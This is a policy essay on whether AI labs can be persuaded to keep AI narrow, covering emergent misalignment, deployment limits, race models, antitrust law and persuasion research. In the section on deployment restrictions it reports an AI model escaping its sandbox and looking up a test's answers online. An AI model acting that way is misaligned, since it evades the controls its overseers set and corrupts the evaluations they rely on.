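This effect, known as emergent misalignment, has held up in further research. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but adds that its cause is still disputed and that the measured amount can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some of what researchers measured may also have been a general loss of ability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

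The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the effect is a good reason not to treat a fine-tuned model as narrow. A company that fine-tunes a model to handle insurance claims still has a general model, and may have changed how it behaves on other subjects.

### Restrictions at deployment

The quickest way to restrict a system is to limit what it can reach, without changing the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes limits that depend on outside controls from those in the system itself. An operator can block a system from sending commands to industrial equipment, disconnect it from the internet, restrict it to approved tools, or allow it to handle only text. Such limits are cheap, precise, and easy for an inspector to understand.

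Deployment limits leave the model's abilities untouched, so the company can lift them by changing a setting, and anyone who steals the model can run it without them. A capable model may also get around the limits itself. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and looked up a test's answers online. Deployment limits are least reliable for the systems that most need them, which is a strong reason to combine them with limits on ability.

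### Rossin's two suggestions

Rossin's own ideas for preventing unwanted generality target a kind of curiosity, in which a system accepts a smaller reward now to explore and earn more later. Rossin suggests that a model with no memory of earlier training examples would never learn that it could earn more reward later, so it would have no incentive to explore.

Today's models already lack that kind of memory. During pretraining, a model has no record of the passages it has seen before, and in reinforcement learning it usually starts each attempt afresh. Only the changes to its parameters carry over, and without those it could not learn at all. Models have still become general, because training on varied data produces varied skills with or without such memory.

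A model can also benefit from exploring within a single attempt, since some systems now take hundreds of steps on one task and can use what they find early to do better later. Rossin compares training to evolution, which shaped the human brain without giving anyone a memory of the process. But evolution produced a curious animal with general abilities, so the comparison counts against the suggestion.

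Removing memory makes more sense once a model is in use, because an agent that couldn't keep notes between sessions would struggle to pursue a plan over several weeks. But losing memory would limit the agent's autonomy more than its breadth, and make it much less useful for long projects.

Rossin also suggests giving a model only as much computing power as its current problem requires, so that it has none left for exploring. Labs already have a reason to economise, since they pay for the computation. But nobody knows in advance how much a hard problem will need, and solving one mostly involves exploring. A programming agent, for example, fixes a bug by reading files and trying changes until one works, so a limit that prevented exploration would also prevent it from fixing the bug.

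Labs are also moving in the opposite direction. *Kimi K2.5* says that working through long tasks one step at a time takes too long and limits how complex the tasks can be, and describes running several agents in parallel to avoid this. Even if a lab imposed a ration, the ration would weaken as methods improved, just as a FLOP limit on training would.

### Where specialists still win

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any field were general ones. This is largely true of programming and most work with language, but not of protein structure or chess. General models have the top scores on tests of coding agents, and many "specialist" language models are fine-tuned general ones.

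Specialized systems do best on stable, well-defined tasks, especially when cost matters. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that on such a task a carefully tuned specialized system will outperform any general one using the same amount of computation. For example, Rathi and Radford needed a program to pick out medical words in their training data. A general language model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A purpose-built pair of models with 122 million parameters in total, trained half on medical research papers, scored 0.88.

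Keeping a system narrow may therefore sacrifice little in routine, well-defined work and a great deal in open-ended work such as programming. Most consumers would lose less from a limit on intelligence than from a limit on breadth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that tasks very often don't need the most intelligent systems, since people commonly ask chatbots for facts, summaries or ideas. A modest general model would serve someone who asks about a tax form and then about dinner, but a superb specialist would be useless for at least one of those questions.

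### The pull towards agents

A developer that wants only a tool may still get better results from an agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own actions. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument is partly economic, because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its recommendations. People are slow and expensive, so a trading program that needs approval for every trade will lose to one that doesn't.

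Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than passive systems. Learning involves choosing which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. A system that has learned to choose well should learn faster and answer better than one that processes whatever it receives. So even a company that wanted only accurate answers would have a reason to train its system to act.

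Later developments support the argument. Labs now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, search for information and run code before they answer, and these models beat earlier ones that simply replied. However, the argument is mainly about autonomy, and a system can be autonomous without being broad. AlphaGo chose which moves to explore and improved by playing against itself, but it learned only to play Go.

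How much breadth an agent needs depends on where it works. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world. An agent that arranges business trips has to read emails, compare prices, use airline websites and cope when a flight is cancelled. Developers can build a narrow agent for a board game, but the more varied an agent's surroundings are, the harder it is to keep the agent narrow without making it fail.

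Gwern's argument shows that tool AIs are at a disadvantage, but not that nobody will use them. Airlines pay for two pilots on flights that one could usually manage, because regulators and passengers care about the rare flight that goes wrong. Society could make the same choice about AI, but a company that made it alone would bear the whole cost.

### How much Tool AI would give up

Aguirre hopes that Tool AI could provide most of what people want from AGI. Carlsmith thinks there may be many ways to build systems that are narrower, less like agents or less concerned with the distant future, and that such systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre tends to hope, and warns advocates of restraint not to downplay them.

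Carlsmith presents this only as a guess, but the comparisons between specialists and general models give it some support. Tools do well at tasks that someone can define in advance, but they help less when most of the effort goes into deciding what to do next. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but scientists still have to choose a target, design a drug, test it and, if it fails, work out why. If those stages take years, a better predictor may save only a small part of the time.

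The loss would probably matter most in alignment research, since Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do most of it. Aguirre's version would preserve some of this help, because a general and intelligent system that took no actions could still suggest experiments and criticise the results. People would have to do the rest, more slowly. Rossin's stricter version would rule out that system too, since a model that understood alignment well enough to give useful advice would hardly be narrow.

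## Whether companies have reason to comply

A lab that builds only narrow AI gives up the most in programming, research and other open-ended work, where general models are strongest. Whether it has reason to accept that loss depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios describes the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In the usual version, police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each prisoner serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve five years instead of one. Trust doesn't help, because even a prisoner who is sure the other will stay silent does better by confessing.

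In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects help will go after the stag, and one who doesn't will settle for a hare. Both outcomes are stable, and the hunters get the better one if they trust each other.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. A company that believes its own superintelligence could kill everyone, including its owners, may not want to build one if nobody else is. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This fits a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, since it would gain if the others stopped. The statement is therefore weak evidence about which game the labs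 are playing.

### A worked example

Carlsmith's extinction risks for two rival countries apply equally well to two labs: 50% if a lab rushes alone, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. Carlsmith gives no figure for both rushing, so this section assumes 55%. The values the lab places on the outcomes are purely illustrative: 0 for extinction, 1 for a world in which it leads, 0.4 for one in which its rival leads, and 0.7 for one they share, whether both held back or both rushed and survived. The lab's expected payoff in each case is the value of the world that results if humanity survives, multiplied by the chance of survival.

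| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Lab rushes | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 |

The lab does better to hold back if its rival does, and better to rush if its rival rushes, so this is a stag hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

0.63*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*)

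which requires *p* to be at least 54%.

Suppose these figures for holding back describe a halt, and staying narrow would preserve business worth 0.05 that a halt would destroy. Staying narrow is then worth 0.68 if the rival also holds back and 0.21 if it doesn't, and it becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 37%. This is a good argument for Rossin's proposal, because a lab would need much less trust in its rival to stay narrow than to stop.

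The advantage is easy to lose, however. A rival could probably cheat on a promise to stay narrow more easily than on a halt, because it would still be training models and outsiders would have to work out what those models could do. If the lab therefore thought its rival 18 percentage points less likely to hold back, the advantage would disappear. Narrowness might also be less safe than a halt. If the risk of extinction with both labs staying narrow were 25% instead of 10%, the lab would need to be 58% confident that its rival would hold back, more than it would need for a halt.

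Real labs also have more than one rival. Suppose a lab has three rivals that decide independently, and one defector does as much damage as the rival in the example. To have reason to comply, the lab would need to think each rival about 82% likely to join a halt, or about 72% likely to stay narrow.

### How the danger changes the game

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the lab thinks the race is. If all four risks are a fifth as large, so that rushing alone carries a 10% risk, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The lab gets 0.90 for rushing and 0.69 for holding back if its rival holds back, and 0.62 for rushing and 0.35 for holding back if its rival rushes. It therefore rushes either way, although both labs would be slightly better off if both held back. Adding 0.05 for staying narrow does not change the lab's choice.

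If the four risks change in proportion, one game turns into the other when the lab puts the risk of rushing alone at about 35%, or 29% with the extra 0.05. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are much lower, at 5 to 10%. On these invented values, a lab that shared their view would have to be made to hold back, even if it trusted its rivals to do so.

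Greater danger has the opposite effect. Carlsmith points out that two labs' alignment efforts might fail for different reasons, so a second rush adds risk. If the failures were fully independent, the chance of surviving two rushes would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Joining a rival's rush would then be worth 0.14, less than the 0.16 for holding back, and the lab would hold back whatever its rival did. But a company that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless and won't want a general slowdown either. It is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, and an appeal to shared survival gives it no reason to agree.

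In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern for two companies that care only about profit. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. Disaster can happen only while the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the rate of disaster the companies would face if they raced.

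| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies that would have raced may be able to hold back together. Safety research can make restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. The model's main weakness is that it assumes both companies can see exactly how far safety research has got and can avoid all risk by staying level with it. Real labs can't see this, and an optimistic lab can always convince itself that it hasn't gone further than safety research allows.

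A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges. Labs in this game must choose to be always safe or always unsafe. They race if the maximum risk is below about 51%, choose safety if it is above about 92%, and may settle on either in between.

### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the teams make no agreements. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

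Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting another team win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to *µ* = 2.

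| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals' progress makes things worse, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. That seems to count against letting labs inspect one another, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so when the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if progress can't stay hidden for long. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once and can't change it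 in response to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies, like labs that want to keep an agreement, can start racing again if they catch a rival cheating.

Armstrong and colleagues' model is also optimistic in assuming that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. No lab can do that for superintelligence today. A lab that stays narrow also withdraws from the race altogether instead of competing with a lower score.

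### Commitments that labs are free to refuse

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives the most encouraging results for voluntary restraint. In its model, two labs race over many rounds for a large prize. A lab can skip safety precautions to save money and move faster, but it may then lose all its gains in a disaster.

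In the model, when unsafe labs move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, labs do better, individually and together, by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, they choose safety without outside pressure. Between those figures, they would all do better if they all chose safety, but they end up taking the risk.

Punishing every unsafe lab helps in the middle zone but can stifle useful innovation when the risk is low. In Han and colleagues' model, labs can instead promise to be safe before the race starts. A lab that breaks its promise is slowed down as punishment, while one that never promised can take risks freely. Over much of the middle zone, the most successful labs promise to be safe, keep the promise if their rival makes it too, and punish cheats. If the rival refuses to promise, they take risks too, so the rival gains no head start by refusing.

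Punishment works well when it slows the cheating lab by 1 unit of speed and the lab that punishes it by only 0.3. When both lose 1, some cheating persists. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution imposed the punishment.

These commitments are voluntary only in that labs can refuse to make them. They are binding once made, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts. Rossin's request includes no penalty, so the model supports a considerably stronger arrangement than Rossin proposes.

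In the model, a disaster also hurts only the unsafe lab, which loses its own gains while its careful rival carries on. Leaving labs free to refuse to promise therefore does little harm when the risk is low. But if a disaster would kill everyone, even a 10% risk is intolerable, and the main worry is the lab that refuses to promise. The labs in the model also learn by copying whichever lab has done best, which is no help against a catastrophe that can happen only once.

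### What one lab can do with a lead

Gan's model does include a shared catastrophe, and in it a lab achieves little by holding back alone. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. If three labs race, each devoting half its computing power to research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the best common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 6%. If only one lab obeys that rule, its rivals cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs.

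Gan also separates the reasons for racing. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time, by 0.25 percentage points. A single lab counts only the third of the danger that falls on itself, so it would want a cut of 0.75 points, and its indifference to its rivals' losses accounts for the extra 0.5. In this scenario, the chance of winning the commercial prize adds another 7.5 points, about fifteen times as much as that indifference. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize adds only about one point.

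These figures rest on assumptions rather than observations of real labs. Gan assumed that labs would devote half their computing power to research, then calculated how strongly the prize would have to motivate them to do so. The speed and the 75% risk also come from a scenario that other forecasters wrote. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than any single number, and it counts against approaching labs one at a time.

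A lab with a lead is in a better position because it can slow down for a while without falling behind. Gan's formula for arrival dates suggests that even a small lead allows a large cut in the computing power used for research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a lab that halves the share it devotes to research finishes only about four months later.

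| Lead over the nearest rival | Share of computing power the leader could devote to research and still tie |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 19% |
| 12 months | 8% |

The table assumes that the rival doesn't speed up and that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace. If research depends more on computing power than that, the leader can't safely cut as much. Unlike a lab that slows down, one that stays narrow makes no progress towards general systems, so a six-month lead lets it stay narrow for six months before it has to resume work on them or fall behind.

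A leading company gains more from giving up its lead if its rival will also slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows to the pace of safety research and lets its rival catch up, and both then stay at that pace permanently. If the rival would race regardless, the leader races too, because slowing down would reduce its expected profits by about 1.5%. That loss is small in this example, but it is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit.

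A laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a front-runner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, describes a front-runner that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard has a chance to take first place. Anthropic says, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is".

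### Revenue, investors and staff

Gan's model leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way, which is central to whether they would find Rossin's request attractive. A frontier lab can sell one general model to programmers, students and law firms and spread the cost of training across them, while a specialist model has fewer customers to cover that cost.

The worked example assumed that staying narrow would preserve business that a halt would destroy. That is plausible for a company that mainly sells specialist systems. For a company that depends on revenue from its chatbot, the reverse may be true, because most proposals for a halt would let it keep selling its existing general models, whereas a strict limit on breadth would take them off the market. If staying narrow left the lab 0.05 worse off than a halt, instead of 0.05 better off, the lab would need to be 72% confident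 in its rival, not 37%. Asking labs only to stop broadening their models would hurt their business less but leave more of the danger in place.

Investors have paid for expected growth as well as current sales. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on the same shares. A chief executive who gave up general models would have to explain the decision to shareholders who had invested because of them. Politicians would also hesitate to demand that companies give up these models, since many voters have pensions invested in the market. The heads of the four largest labs have endorsed a slower pace even if it reduces growth, but they could more easily defend a joint pledge to investors than a decision to slow down alone.

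Staff are a more promising source of pressure. Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one person from Apple. If enough such people refused to build general systems, a lab would have to take their objections seriously. So far, most worried staff have asked for coordination instead. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down.

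Individual resignations have had less effect. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI replaced him and carried on. Staff can also work against restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but a board that tried to keep its company's AI narrow could face the same threat if staff disagreed.

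Legal liability may currently discourage companies from being cautious, although it could encourage caution. Labs that agree with their rivals not to build a dangerous general model can be sued immediately, because the agreement may break antitrust law, whereas a lab that builds one usually faces no liability until the model harms someone.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These usually include agreements to limit output, and Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

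Labs could also coordinate by dividing up the work. If one lab took medicine, another law and a third programming, each could stay fairly narrow without losing customers to the others. This would address much of the worry about rivals, but it would also violate antitrust law. Felstead's 2025 paper describes an agreement to divide markets by product category as a "classic example" of *per se* illegal conduct.

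Felstead compares four versions of a pause that researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In each, evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and developers pause work when a model fails.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract with one another | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
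| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test still limits another lab's output |
| The law requires the pause | None |

Rossin's request is legally safe if each lab answers it alone. But the calculations above show that a lab has far more reason to hold back if it can count on its rivals to do the same. Commitments, verification and penalties for leaving would provide that assurance, but Felstead notes that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

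Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A court might accept that, but a lab could spend years in litigation first, and if it lost, it would owe its customers three times their losses.

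Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after the companies' leaders publicly endorsed a slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by its own decision or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

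The plaintiffs' case may be weak. Felstead points out in a 2025 paper that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which companies follow one another's actions without an agreement, as a violation. Three executives who endorse a rival's essay on the day it appears might be doing no more than that. But the lawsuit gives every lab's lawyers a reason to discourage firmer coordination.

### Proposals to change the law

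Amodei foresaw the problem in September and asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. The companies have since gone further, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned their sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

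Companies have often used safety as an excuse for rules that suit them, and a broad antitrust exemption could let the leading labs slow down together while keeping prices high. A narrower change need not allow this. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects many joint research projects. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not triple that amount. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk. Felstead would make the exception temporary and open to review.

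Felstead also proposes an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, based on one Congress created in 2015 for cybersecurity threats. That would help labs warn one another, but it wouldn't let them agree to keep their AI narrow.

The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal. A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department intends to challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests.

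The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) generally oppose an exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance, and several mention business review letters. One warns that if agencies start to weigh safety against competition, companies will ask them to weigh other social goals too.

Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to correct, but it would leave labs with much of their legal risk, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue despite a favourable letter from the Justice Department. A law that required labs to pause or to limit their models would remove almost all of that risk, since a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

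## Whether the wording of the request changes who agrees

Rossin hopes researchers will agree to keep AI narrow partly because the request leaves them "a line of retreat". They could admit that AGI is extremely dangerous and still go to work the next day. If Rossin is right, a campaigner who just asked for something easier could win over people who would refuse a halt.

A campaigner can make a request easier to agree to by changing what it asks for, as Rossin does in asking for narrow AI instead of a halt, or by changing only the words, for instance by calling a slowdown "pacing". There is considerably better evidence that changing what is asked for works than that changing only the words does.

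### The line of retreat

Yudkowsky originally recommended leaving a line of retreat as a way to examine one's own beliefs. For example, someone afraid of being laid off should work out how long their savings would last and what other jobs are available before estimating how likely the layoff is. Having a plan makes the bad outcome less frightening, so fear distorts the estimate less.

Rossin changes Yudkowsky's idea by applying it to other people. Yudkowsky's worried employee faces the real consequences of losing the job, however bad they are, while Rossin offers researchers a consequence that may be milder than the danger warrants. A researcher could also follow Yudkowsky's advice without Rossin's offer. A skilled machine-learning engineer who thought about leaving a frontier lab would probably realize that other well-paid work was available, and might then find a halt less threatening too.

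A line of retreat helps only people who deny the danger because they would lose too much by admitting it. Many lab employees already admit it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world is in a "deadly race" and that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Someone who believes this can accept the danger and still see little point in restraint by one lab. They need assurance that other labs will also hold back, which a gentler request doesn't provide.

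### Experiments on solution aversion

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay tested whether people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated either a regulatory policy to address it, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market one, such as innovative green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22% of Republicans who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

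Liberals reacted similarly when the subject was crime. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is an imprecise estimate because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If about 30 Republicans saw each policy, the true gap could plausibly be from 10 to 56 points.

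Later experiments support the basic finding. In *Not My Pandemic*, which had 438 participants, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers highlighted government regulation. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ and paired them with liberal or conservative solutions. The two sides then disagreed about how serious the issues were. Some people played down a problem because they disliked the solution, while others exaggerated it because they liked the solution, an effect the researchers call "solution attraction".

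Something similar could happen to opinion about AI. Steve Bannon signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but some conservatives may start to doubt that the danger exists if voters come to associate it mainly with Bernie Sanders's bill.

Larger studies of climate opinion give less reason to hope that the right message will persuade people. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) studied 4,000 American adults and found no evidence that motivated reasoning helps to explain climate denial. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well on supporters of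 both parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

Changing only the language seems to achieve even less. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt in 2026 to win over conservatives by presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of persuasion research, explains that such failures are common because the same kind of message may help in one study and backfire in the next, and most experiments test only one example of each kind.

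The choice of remedy probably affects whether people admit a problem, though usually by much less than 33 points. The effect on lab staff is harder to predict. A halt threatens their income and life's work as well as their politics, which should strengthen their aversion. But they know the subject well and discuss it constantly, so one outsider's proposal should change their beliefs less than it would change those of someone new to the subject. The solution-aversion experiments also measured what people said shortly after reading a few paragraphs, whereas Rossin needs researchers to change how they work for years.

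### What polls have found

Americans accept strong measures on AI when pollsters describe them. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. A combined 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable, and 73% wanted strong regulation. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, but a loaded question could not easily explain the wide gap between 64% and 5%.

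In 2023 polls, wording may have changed support for a pause on AI research by up to ten points, but more people supported a pause than opposed it in every version. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had asked about a pause in several ways and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure.

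Experts agree most readily to a conditional request. *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett's proposal for pauses triggered by failed tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Researchers were much more divided when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 with a question that had no such condition. Roughly 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster. The two surveys covered different people, so the condition may not explain the whole difference. But "sufficiently" lets each expert choose the threshold, so an expert who thinks labs have already reached it and one who thinks they never will can both agree to the sentence.

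None of these questions was about keeping AI narrow. Public support would also matter less for Rossin's request than for a law, because legislators, unlike labs, need votes.

### Three public appeals

The best-known appeals of the past few years asked for very different things.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
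| Request | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Support work on tools for pacing automated AI research |
| Who would have to act | All labs, or governments if the labs refused | Not specified | The US government, with other countries |
| What a lab would give up immediately | Its next, more powerful model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company leaders who signed | Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Connor Leahy of Conjecture, Elon Musk | No head of a frontier lab | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines |

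Fortune (2023) listed Musk, Mostaque and Leahy among the first 1,100 people to sign the pause letter. Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month but had not yet announced it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the 2025 statement's signatories, who included five Nobel laureates, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. However, the people who would have had to obey the prohibition did not sign. The 2026 statement was the first of the three to gain support from a large part of the labs' leadership, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

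In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz credits much of this success to the wording. The signers asked only for preparations, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and they did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. Mowshowitz thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

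The signers agreed on less than one might assume from their number. One of them, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that another, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. It would be harder to get both of them to sign a request for narrow AI, since that would require a lab to change what it builds.

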